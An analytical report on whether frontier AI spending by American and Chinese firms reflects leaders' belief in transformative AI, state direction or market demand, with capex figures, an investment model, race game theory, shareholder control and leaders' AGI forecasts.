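# How lab leaders' beliefs about transformative AI shape the race between the United States and China

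## What could be driving the spending on frontier AI, and how could one tell?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of its day. Training and running it requires data centres full of specialised chips, which a handful of American and Chinese companies are buying faster than ever in 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Tencent and Alibaba together reported capital expenditure of 131.9 billion yuan, about $20 billion, in the same quarter, according to a press total in 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026). That total leaves out ByteDance, a private company.

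Several leaders of frontier AI companies say that AI will soon match or surpass human beings, and that it matters a great deal who gets there first. They may be spending because they believe this. But they also have customers who want more computing than they can supply, and governments that treat AI as a national priority. What could slow the spending depends on how much of it comes from belief, how much from government direction, and how much from customers and investors. If leaders changed their minds, the spending driven by belief would slow, but slowing the rest would take a government decision or a fall in orders.

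### Terms and firms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a firm spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and networking equipment. It includes more than spending on frontier AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and even there a server may host a bank's records instead of a language model.

Transformative AI is any AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability rather than its effect, as AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the most competent humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The Chinese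 term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so an official in Beijing who calls for its development may mean only a system that handles many tasks.

A frontier lab is a company or division that trains the most capable general models. A hyperscaler runs very large data centres and rents out computing power. Some firms are both, and some labs rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers.

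| Firm | Who runs it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Frontier lab, maker of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Frontier lab, maker of Claude |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, under Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai | Frontier lab inside a hyperscaler |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Social media and advertising company with its own frontier lab |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Frontier lab, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX |
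| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | Hyperscaler and large investor in OpenAI |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy | Hyperscaler and online retailer |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Frontier lab that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu | Hyperscaler and online retailer, maker of the Qwen models |
| Tencent | Pony Ma | Games, messaging and cloud company |
| ByteDance | Liang Rubo | Owner of the video app Douyin, maker of the Doubao chatbot |
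| Baidu | Robin Li | Search and cloud company |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Start-up, maker of the Kimi models |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Zhang Peng; the founder is Tang Jie | Start-up, maker of the GLM models |

Google's entry in the table is recent. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

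### Three drivers

Conviction is a leader's belief that transformative AI is near and that being at the frontier when it arrives matters greatly. Both parts are necessary, because a leader who expects AGI in three years but thinks latecomers will be able to buy it cheaply has no reason to hurry. The newsletter ChinaTalk uses the slang term "AGI-pilled" for a similar belief that justifies large-scale investment: that AI is likely to surpass humans in essentially all relevant cognitive work within years rather than decades.

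State direction is spending that a government orders, funds or steers through plans, subsidies, contracts or rules. Market signals are revenue, signed orders, share prices and the cost of capital, which a firm can consult when deciding how much to invest.

An executive can invoke more than one of these reasons at once. ChinaTalk quotes Eddie Wu as saying that Alibaba's ultimate goal is AGI, and that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, achieving it "would create the world's largest industry". This is both a conviction and a commercial forecast, and one can separate the two by asking whether the demand exists yet. Orders already on the books are a market signal, while revenue that depends on a machine nobody has built is a matter of conviction, even if the forecast is detailed. Share prices are harder to classify because they can reflect investors' own convictions.

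### What each driver predicts

The timing of spending is one clue to what drives it. A lab leader who believes transformative AI is coming should spend before orders arrive, and spend more after revising a forecast, for example when a model does something the leader had thought was years away. A firm that follows the market should expand as orders come in. State-directed spending should follow the calendar of plans and budgets, and change suddenly when a subsidy opens or a rule changes.

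Data centres take time to build, so any firm that expects to grow must spend before it earns. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports Wu as saying that capital spending has to come first for growth to follow, and that he expects to recover the money within three years. A three-year payback is an ordinary commercial claim that does not depend on AGI. Spending ahead of revenue therefore suggests conviction about AGI only when the gap is longer than construction and normal growth would explain.

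A second test is to compare firms with similar customers and borrowing costs. If market signals drive spending, each firm should spend roughly in line with its orders. If leaders' convictions drive it, budgets should differ depending on who is in charge. If the state directs it, spending should rise with closeness to the government, with state-owned companies and public contractors spending the most.

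Baidu and Alibaba differ in both their leaders' stated views on AGI and their approach to spending. Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI. In November 2026, Baidu's management told analysts that it would invest first where demand was clear and would not blindly chase foundation models, the large general models on which AI products are built, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*. Alibaba, whose chief executive names AGI as the goal, raised its capital expenditure by 60% in the same quarter. We would expect this difference if leaders' beliefs about AGI drove spending, and Baidu was not short of money, with 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments. But Baidu's total revenue fell by 1% that quarter while Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 53%, so two firms that cared only about sales might have made the same choices.

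Bad news should be more revealing, because a firm then has to choose which signal to follow. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, its largest one-day fall ever, and Amazon's fell roughly 7%. Both companies kept their spending plans for the year, about $220 billion at Amazon and $195–205 billion at Alphabet, and said they would spend more in 2027.

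A firm with plenty of orders can ignore its share price for commercial reasons, so the spending may not reflect conviction. Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled, and investors' disappointment with Alphabet was about its slowing search business. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had grown by 48%, and the company's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Jassy defended Amazon's plan as a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald, who keeps a tally for each company, counted no mentions of superintelligence at Amazon, the largest spender of the four.

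Two other kinds of bad news would better show whether market demand or belief in transformative AI is driving the spending. If orders fell and stayed low, a firm that follows the market should stop building, while one whose leader is convinced that transformative AI is coming should continue for as long as it could borrow. If the models stopped improving, the convinced leader should lose the reason to hurry, but a firm with paying customers would keep serving them. Neither had happened by late 2026.

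### Rivalry and the supply of chips

A leader who doubts that AGI is near may still match a competitor's budget, because customers and researchers tend to go where the best models are. Google faced this pressure in 2026. Its next flagship model was months late, and it had lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with those two labs. A firm in that position has reason to spend regardless of what its leaders think about AGI. One leader's belief can therefore raise spending at rival firms, so a rise in spending at all the firms doesn't show that their leaders share that belief.

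Limited chip supply works the other way, by holding spending below what a firm wants. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter came in below analysts' predictions, which Hood attributed partly to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Chinese firms face a stricter limit because American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Wu said in November 2026 that changing government policies on computing might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term building targets. A cut made for that reason would not be evidence that Alibaba had lost faith in AI or lacked customers. Scarcity can also raise spending without a firm becoming more ambitious. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to more expensive chip components.

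It is disputed how far limited access to chips explains the smaller Chinese budgets. In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer holds that Chinese firms would build clusters of 100,000 chips, as American firms do, if they could get the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, often underused clusters, so what was missing was belief. One could test these views by watching where new chips go if the supply grows. They should go into big clusters at the leading labs if chips are the constraint, but be spread as thinly as the old ones if belief is.

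### Why the evidence is hard to read

Lab leaders' statements are imperfect evidence of what they believe, because professing a belief in transformative AI also attracts capital, staff and political favour. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned American spies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer accepts that some who warn of a race with China are true believers, but says others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. The same person can have both kinds of motive, since someone who sincerely expects AGI also has good reason to raise money by saying so.

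A public statement is stronger evidence of belief the more likely believers are to make it than non-believers. Suppose a leader who thinks AGI is near would say so in public with probability 0.9, and a leader who doesn't think so but is raising money would say it with probability 0.6. Hearing the claim multiplies the odds that the leader sincerely believes it by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A listener who began at even odds should therefore move only from 50% to 60%.

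Liang Wenfeng's statement about DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI", is better evidence of belief. When ChinaTalk quoted him, DeepSeek had no outside investors, and he had complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns, so talking about AGI was unlikely to bring him much money. The same words would be weaker evidence from someone in the middle of a funding round, though they may still have helped Liang recruit. Hassabis's statements are harder to interpret. In August 2026 he told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he had worked towards it all his life, in a note reproduced in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). A lifelong commitment is hard to fake, but he was writing to staff whom rivals were poaching. When Google presented its results to shareholders in October, Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence there either.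 Because researchers and shareholders are different audiences, neither an executive's enthusiasm before one nor silence before the other proves much about what the executive believes.

Spending is harder to fake than talk, but it doesn't show why a firm bought something. A firm can use the same chips to train a more capable model one month and answer customers' questions the next. It is also unclear whose motive to count when a frontier lab rents computing from a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler sees a signed order, which is a clear market signal, but the lab may have placed that order because its leader expects AGI. In that case, the leader's belief appears as demand in the hyperscaler's accounts. 饶 lists model training by AI labs among the sources of Alibaba's cloud growth.

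Comparisons between countries also depend on the measure used. American firms spend many times as much in total as Chinese ones, but they are also much larger. According to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), capital expenditure in the second quarter was 25% of revenue for the big Chinese cloud firms and 33% for the American ones. The American firms still spend more relative to their size, but that gap is far smaller than the gap in total spending.

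### A race between companies or between states

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI first and that losing would be disastrous. It conflates two contests, one between companies and one between states. Companies compete for customers, researchers and the best model, and their nearest rivals are often in the same country. The labs that took Google's staff, for example, were American. A race between states would require governments to treat AI as decisive and commit resources to getting it first. Such a race would likely involve secrecy and central control of computing power.

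By those signs, the second race is much harder to find than the first. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they take the American government's repeated loosening of its chip controls as a sign that it has not raced consistently either. ChinaTalk's Believer, however, points to meetings between Liang and China's top leaders and to a trillion-yuan AI financing programme from the state-owned Bank of China, and suspects that Chinese officials use cautious language to avoid alarming Washington.

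The two governments may not agree on what counts as winning. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, the race is over diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use, and a country could win it without building AGI.

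## Why would belief in transformative AI make a firm spend more?

A firm can recover the cost of a new data centre through ordinary sales or government support. It can also profit if the data centre puts it at the frontier when transformative AI arrives, but its leader will count on that return only if they expect transformative AI to arrive. Whether this belief changes the decision to build depends on how much of the cost the firm would recover anyway. The investment rule below is our own illustration and uses round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any company.

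### An investment rule

A firm should spend an extra amount C if

R + S + p × d × V > C

where

- R is the ordinary revenue, after running costs, that the firm would recover from the spending even if AI stayed much as it is today;
- S is state support, such as a grant or a tax break;
- p is the leader's probability that transformative AI arrives in time, while the new equipment is still useful;
- d is how much the spending raises the firm's chance of being at the frontier at that point;
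- V is the value of being there rather than among the followers.

The product p × d × V is an expected value. It multiplies the size of the prize by the chance that the firm wins it because of this spending.

Consider a firm deciding whether to spend C = $100 billion on data centres. It expects to recover R = $60 billion from ordinary customers and receive no state support (S = 0). Building would raise its chance of being at the frontier by d = 10 percentage points, and that position would be worth V = $4 trillion if transformative AI arrives. The firm is $40 billion short from ordinary business, and d × V is $400 billion, so the break-even probability of transformative AI, p, is 40/400, or 10%. A leader who puts the probability at 5% expects a return of 60 + 20 = $80 billion and declines. A leader with the same customers and the same bank who puts it at 30% expects 60 + 120 = $180 billion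 and builds.

A high p isn't enough by itself. If the leader at 30% thought followers could soon copy whatever the winner had, V might be only $1 trillion. The expected return would then be 60 + 30 = $90 billion, and this leader would also decline.

If customers pay more, so that R = $100 billion, both leaders build, because even someone who thinks transformative AI is impossible breaks even. An outsider therefore learns nothing about a leader's p from the decision to build. A subsidy has the same effect. If R is $60 billion again, state support of $20 billion halves the break-even p to 5%, and support of $40 billion reduces it to zero. The believer and the sceptic behave differently only when the cost exceeds what customers and the government together will cover.

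The rule also explains why a convinced leader doesn't spend without limit. It applies to each extra $100 billion separately, and d should shrink as a firm builds more. If the first $100 billion adds 10 points to the chance of being at the frontier, the second might add 4 and the third 1. The break-even p would then rise from 10% to 25% to 100%, so a leader who puts p at 30% would spend $200 billion but not a third $100 billion.

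One weakness of the rule is that R is also a forecast. A leader who expects AI to improve quickly will probably also expect more customers next year, so that belief can affect R as well as p.

### How one believer can pull in sceptics

A firm's gain from spending depends on what its rivals spend. If nobody else is building, a firm near the front may stay there without spending an extra $100 billion, so d is small. Once a rival builds, a firm that doesn't build falls behind. Suppose this raises d from 10 to 25 points. Then d × V is $1 trillion and the break-even p falls to 4%. The leader at 5%, who declined before, now expects a return of 60 + 50 = $110 billion on the $100 billion and builds, though no more convinced about transformative AI than before.

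| Case | R | S | d | Break-even p | Leader at 5% | Leader at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60bn | 0 | 10% | 10% | Declines | Builds |
| More customers | $100bn | 0 | 10% | 0% | Builds | Builds |
| Subsidy | $60bn | $40bn | 10% | 0% | Builds | Builds |
| A rival builds | $60bn | 0 | 25% | 4% | Builds | Builds |
| A rival is far ahead | $60bn | 0 | 1% | 100% | Declines | Declines |

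This pressure doesn't affect someone who puts p at zero, since any d multiplied by zero is zero. But R includes any revenue the firm keeps by matching a rival, so even a complete sceptic may end up building.

Rivalry can also discourage spending. If a competitor is so far ahead that spending $100 billion adds only one percentage point to the chance of catching up, even a lab leader who is certain about transformative AI would expect only to break even. So we should expect one believer's spending to make firms close behind spend more, and perhaps to make firms further behind drop out.

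### Formal models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

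The authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The trim also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

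ε × s × e/µ = ε/n, so s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Less intuitively, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the same two hostile teams learn their own capabilities. More competitors usually add to the danger too, but they make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

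This model describes how much safety the competing teams give up. It does not include money, so it cannot show that racing firms spend more. But the gain from winning, s × e, also applies to spending, and it grows with enmity. A leader who thinks it would be a calamity for a particular rival to build transformative AI first will set V well above the profits at stake and accept a lower p before building. The race narrative could therefore raise spending even among leaders whose timelines have not changed.

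*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual argument that states have to race as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it. Each of two countries gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

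Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the payoff of 4 for racing alone is too high. A country that races alone also risks losing control of its own AI, or provoking a preventive war by a rival that fears domination. It is also unclear whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. They also deny that the rival's choice is fixed, because racing makes the other side more likely to race and diplomacy can make it less likely. They accept, however, that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race.

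That concession turns the dispute into one about the other side's intentions. If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same, each side does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other. An American leader who wrongly believed that China was racing could start a race that neither country wanted.

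Their critique is about states and is weaker for firms. Competing companies have fewer ways to commit to restraint than governments, which can negotiate and verify agreements. Any one firm would also bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe that affects everyone, so a leader who counts only the firm's losses will still overvalue being ahead.

### The argument from regret

Executives often defend AI spending by comparing the risks of spending too little and too much. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), a Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might have overbuilt by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Alphabet's capital expenditure was then $13 billion a quarter.

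His reason was that if Alphabet built too much, the infrastructure would have a long useful life and the company could use it elsewhere in the business. That has little to do with AGI. In terms of the rule, he was claiming that R stays close to C even when the AI forecast is wrong. If surplus capacity raised R to $95 billion in the starting case, the break-even p would fall to 1.25%, and the firm would need hardly any belief in transformative AI. The same analyst asked whether models were about to stop improving, and Pichai said there was enough room for improvement either way.

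Pichai's argument is strongest for a firm that overbuilds alone. Google can move spare servers from AI training to search or video. But if every large firm overbuilds at once, they will all try to rent out spare capacity, and R will fall just when they are relying on it.

Zuckerberg's version depends much more on belief. When he spoke on a podcast in September 2025, Meta had already set up a superintelligence lab and committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and infrastructure through 2028. He said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). A company that built for superintelligence in five years, he argued, would be out of position if it became possible in three, though he accepted that AI might be a bubble and named the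 railways and the dot-com boom as precedents.

Comparing the two mistakes means weighing how likely each one is as well as how much it costs. In the starting case, a firm that builds when transformative AI isn't coming loses $40 billion. A firm that declines when it is coming gives up $400 billion of expected value but saves $40 billion, so its regret is $360 billion, nine times the cost of the first mistake. A leader who wanted only to avoid the largest possible regret would build at any p above zero. But for the leader at 5%, the odds against transformative AI are nineteen to one, which outweighs the nine-to-one difference in cost, so the better decision is still to decline.

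Zuckerberg's sum is harder to justify than the $40 billion in the example. If a firm stands to lose $200 billion and d × V is $400 billion, its leader needs a p above 50%. At a p of 10%, d × V would have to exceed $2 trillion, which is the value of a 20-point better chance at a $10 trillion prize. Someone who sincerely thinks superintelligence could be three years away may well believe numbers like these. But Zuckerberg also assumes that more data centres would put Meta in front, and a firm can spend a great deal and still have the fourth-best model.

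### Who is able to act on the belief

A convinced leader also needs the power to spend. At most companies, shareholders who disagree can replace the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. Zuckerberg doesn't face this threat because Meta has two classes of voting stock. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, which gave him 60.8% of the votes on April 1, 2026. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) puts the figure at 60.6% by November.

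Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta but owns only about 13% of it (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). If Meta misspent $200 billion, he would bear about $26 billion of the loss and the other shareholders would bear $174 billion. He would also collect only 13% of any gains, so on money alone, the probability of success p at which the spending breaks even is the same for him as for them. But anything he values that they don't share in, such as directing the most important technology of his lifetime, raises the value of success V for him and not for them, and his majority of the votes lets him act on it.

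Zuckerberg's votes give him control of Meta, but the company still has to find the cash for its AI build-out. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Meta was planning to sell up to $95 billion of stock to fund the build-out, which would be the largest share sale in its history. Meta also planned a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

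Zuckerberg's voting majority was not in immediate danger. Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost it, according to a filing cited in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). He could also sell the new non-voting shares to pay a possible California wealth tax without giving up votes. Shareholders sued to block the plan (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). Investors who buy non-voting stock can't overrule him, but they can insist on a lower price, which makes each new data centre more expensive for Meta.

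Alphabet's founders together control the company. Its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Larry Page with 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin with 25.3% as of April 6, 2026, which gives them a joint majority. Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1%. He can keep to a spending plan through a bad week on the stock market as long as both founders support him, so their p may matter more than his.

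In June 2026 Alphabet also turned to outside investors, beginning a series of stock sales that included $10 billion of shares for the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet (2026) expected to raise about $85 billion, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) gives the final size as $90 billion, of which Alphabet could sell $40 billion gradually on the open market. The founders kept their majority. Pichai told investors that demand for Alphabet's AI was well above supply, and he did not mention AGI. Investors who accept that argument are betting on R, and they can buy the stock without holding any particular belief about transformative AI.

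While DeepSeek had no outside investors, Liang Wenfeng could act on his own p without persuading anyone, but he could spend only what he and his hedge fund could afford. A founder who funds a firm himself can therefore act on his beliefs more easily at a small scale than at the scale of Meta or Alphabet.

OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside funding. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta's survival did not depend on AI succeeding, but that it was an open question how far those two labs could keep raising money, which would depend partly on economic conditions outside their control. Such a lab can build ahead of its revenue only if some investors also find the bet worthwhile. If the typical fund puts p at 5% and a few large ones put it at 20%, those few may be enough to finance the lab. But if they change their minds, or higher interest rates give them a better use for their money, the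 lab has to stop building even though its leader is as convinced as before.

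## What do American lab leaders believe, and does their spending follow it?

Most leaders of American frontier labs say that AI will match or surpass human beings within a few years. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon avoid giving a date, yet Amazon has the largest budget. A test of whether belief drives spending therefore has to consider which came first, whether the two change together, and what comparable firms do.

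### When they expect it

Altman's forecasts have become more urgent. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). If that means 2,000 to 5,000 days, superintelligence would arrive between early 2030 and mid-2038. A year later he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if models could not do things beyond human ability by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). In a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point when AI advances too fast for people to understand or control (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

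OpenAI has also set dates that outsiders can check. In October 2025, Altman said the company was on course to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026". In early 2025 Hassabis said human-level AI was "probably three to five years away", which would be 2028–2030. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote both as evidence that the industry's leaders expect AGI soon. Amodei gave only an earliest date, so he would not be wrong if such AI had not arrived by the end of 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away.

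Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

Zuckerberg came to the subject later. In July 2025 he wrote that the rest of the decade was likely to be "the decisive period" for the path superintelligence would take, according to The Guardian's *Zuckerberg claims 'superintelligence is now in sight'* (2025). In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026, he said people would be using superintelligence "in the next few years".

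At Google, Pichai is more restrained than the scientists who work for him. In June 2025 he predicted AGI slightly after 2030 and said its definition mattered less than AI's progress by then. When he announced Hassabis's new role in August 2026, he told staff that Hassabis described humanity as "in the foothills of the singularity", but he opened the note with products and customers (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, called AGI the lab's long-term goal in November 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article adds that the definition of AGI remains unsettled.

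Nadella said in February 2025 that a company declaring it had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that his test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. AI that caused such growth would count as transformative under almost any definition. Jassy told Amazon's staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Neither man claimed to know when transformative AI would come.

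| Leader | Forecast made | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any single human | 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | About 2030–2038 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | 2026 at the earliest |
| Hassabis | Early 2025 | Human-level AI | 2028–2030 |
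| Pichai | June 2025 | AGI | Slightly after 2030 |
| Zuckerberg | August 2026 | Superintelligence in people's hands | The next few years |
| Nadella, Jassy | 2025 | Large economic effects | No date for AGI |

The leaders are forecasting different things, so comparing their dates makes some disagreements look bigger than they are and others harder to see. Hassabis and Altman could both be right if human-level AI came in 2029 and superintelligence in 2033.

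### What they expect it to do

Altman has given very different accounts of how much AGI will matter. In December 2024 he guessed that it would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", because the world would go on mostly the same during a long transition to superintelligence (Heath, in The Verge). Two years later he predicted nanobots and a space elevator. The two accounts are consistent if the large effects come from superintelligence, but an investor who heard only the first would have less reason to pay for a lab to be at the frontier when AGI arrives.

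Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about jobs. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Zuckerberg expects AI to increase employment over time, because people will use it to invent things and start businesses. He wrote in August 2026 that he didn't understand why anyone who thinks AI will eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. Amodei usually answers that AI will come anyway, so it is better to have careful companies at the frontier.

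The disagreement that bears most on spending is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design and train better successors. Kavukcuoglu said in November 2026 that it was a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. AI mostly wrote about 44% of the lab's code changes in April and 91% in September, though engineers still had to guide or add to about 88% of changes. Jasjeet Sekhon, the lab's chief strategy officer, has called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's capital expenditure, Amir Efrati reported in The Information. This is unusually direct evidence that someone inside a hyperscaler believes in self-improvement, since Sekhon was explaining why the spending made sense. But Sekhon doesn't set Alphabet's budget. Pichai does, and he pointed to customers when he spoke to investors.

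Zuckerberg's essay contains the most explicit argument from self-improvement to data centres. He thinks a lab will fall behind if it doesn't let its AI direct a lot of computing power towards improving itself. He also wants people to direct most of the world's AI, so that no single system becomes dominant. Meta and other companies would therefore need enough computing power for both. For example, if keeping up takes 10 gigawatts for self-improvement and 80% of capacity has to serve people, those companies would need 50 gigawatts between them.

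One of Zuckerberg's own figures weakens the argument. He says a self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. A lab with 1% of the world's computing power would then have slightly more effective computing power than all the others combined. If the others doubled their data centres, it would still have about half as much as they had together. Building more data centres protects against domination only if several labs find such improvements at about the same time, which Zuckerberg calls the simplest way a balance could survive.

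Altman has a similar fear but proposes the opposite policy. He told staff about a possible endgame in which one firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. On November 30, 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. A binding limit would reduce the benefit of getting ahead, and so the reason to spend early. Zuckerberg opposes anything that slows American model releases "even by a month".

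### Did belief come before revenue?

At the labs, belief in AGI came years before the commercial incentive to build it. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, according to SmarterX's *Hassabis and Dean Headline Google AI Leadership Changes*. In 2010 there was no market for general-purpose AI, and the image-recognition breakthrough that made neural networks fashionable was still two years away, so founding an AGI company made commercial sense only to someone who believed AGI was possible.

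OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab and didn't sell access to a model until 2020. Altman told Bloomberg in *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) that its recruiting pitch had been "just come build AGI". He said the idea was so heretical that it put off 99% of people, and those who remained were the most original thinkers. OpenAI often offered researchers much less money than its competitors did, so those who joined gave up pay to work on AGI.

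Anthropic followed in 2021, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. They believed AI would become very powerful as researchers trained larger models, and they wanted a lab that put safety first. Anthropic raised over $700 million in its first two years and did not release its Claude chatbot until 2023.

Rivalry was one of the founders' motives from the start. In 2015, when Google already owned DeepMind, Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they wanted AI developed differently. So DeepMind's existence helped lead to OpenAI, which helped lead to Anthropic. This kind of rivalry depends on believing that advanced AI is possible, because founders wouldn't start a lab to beat Google to something they thought couldn't be built.

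Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019, is harder to attribute to belief in AGI alone. OpenAI had no commercial product, and the two companies announced the deal as a way to build AGI. But an email released in the American government's antitrust case against Google shows another motive. A month before the deal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far ahead Google was in AI. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, saying it explained why he wanted to invest. Microsoft also gained a large cloud customer, because OpenAI agreed to run its models on Azure.

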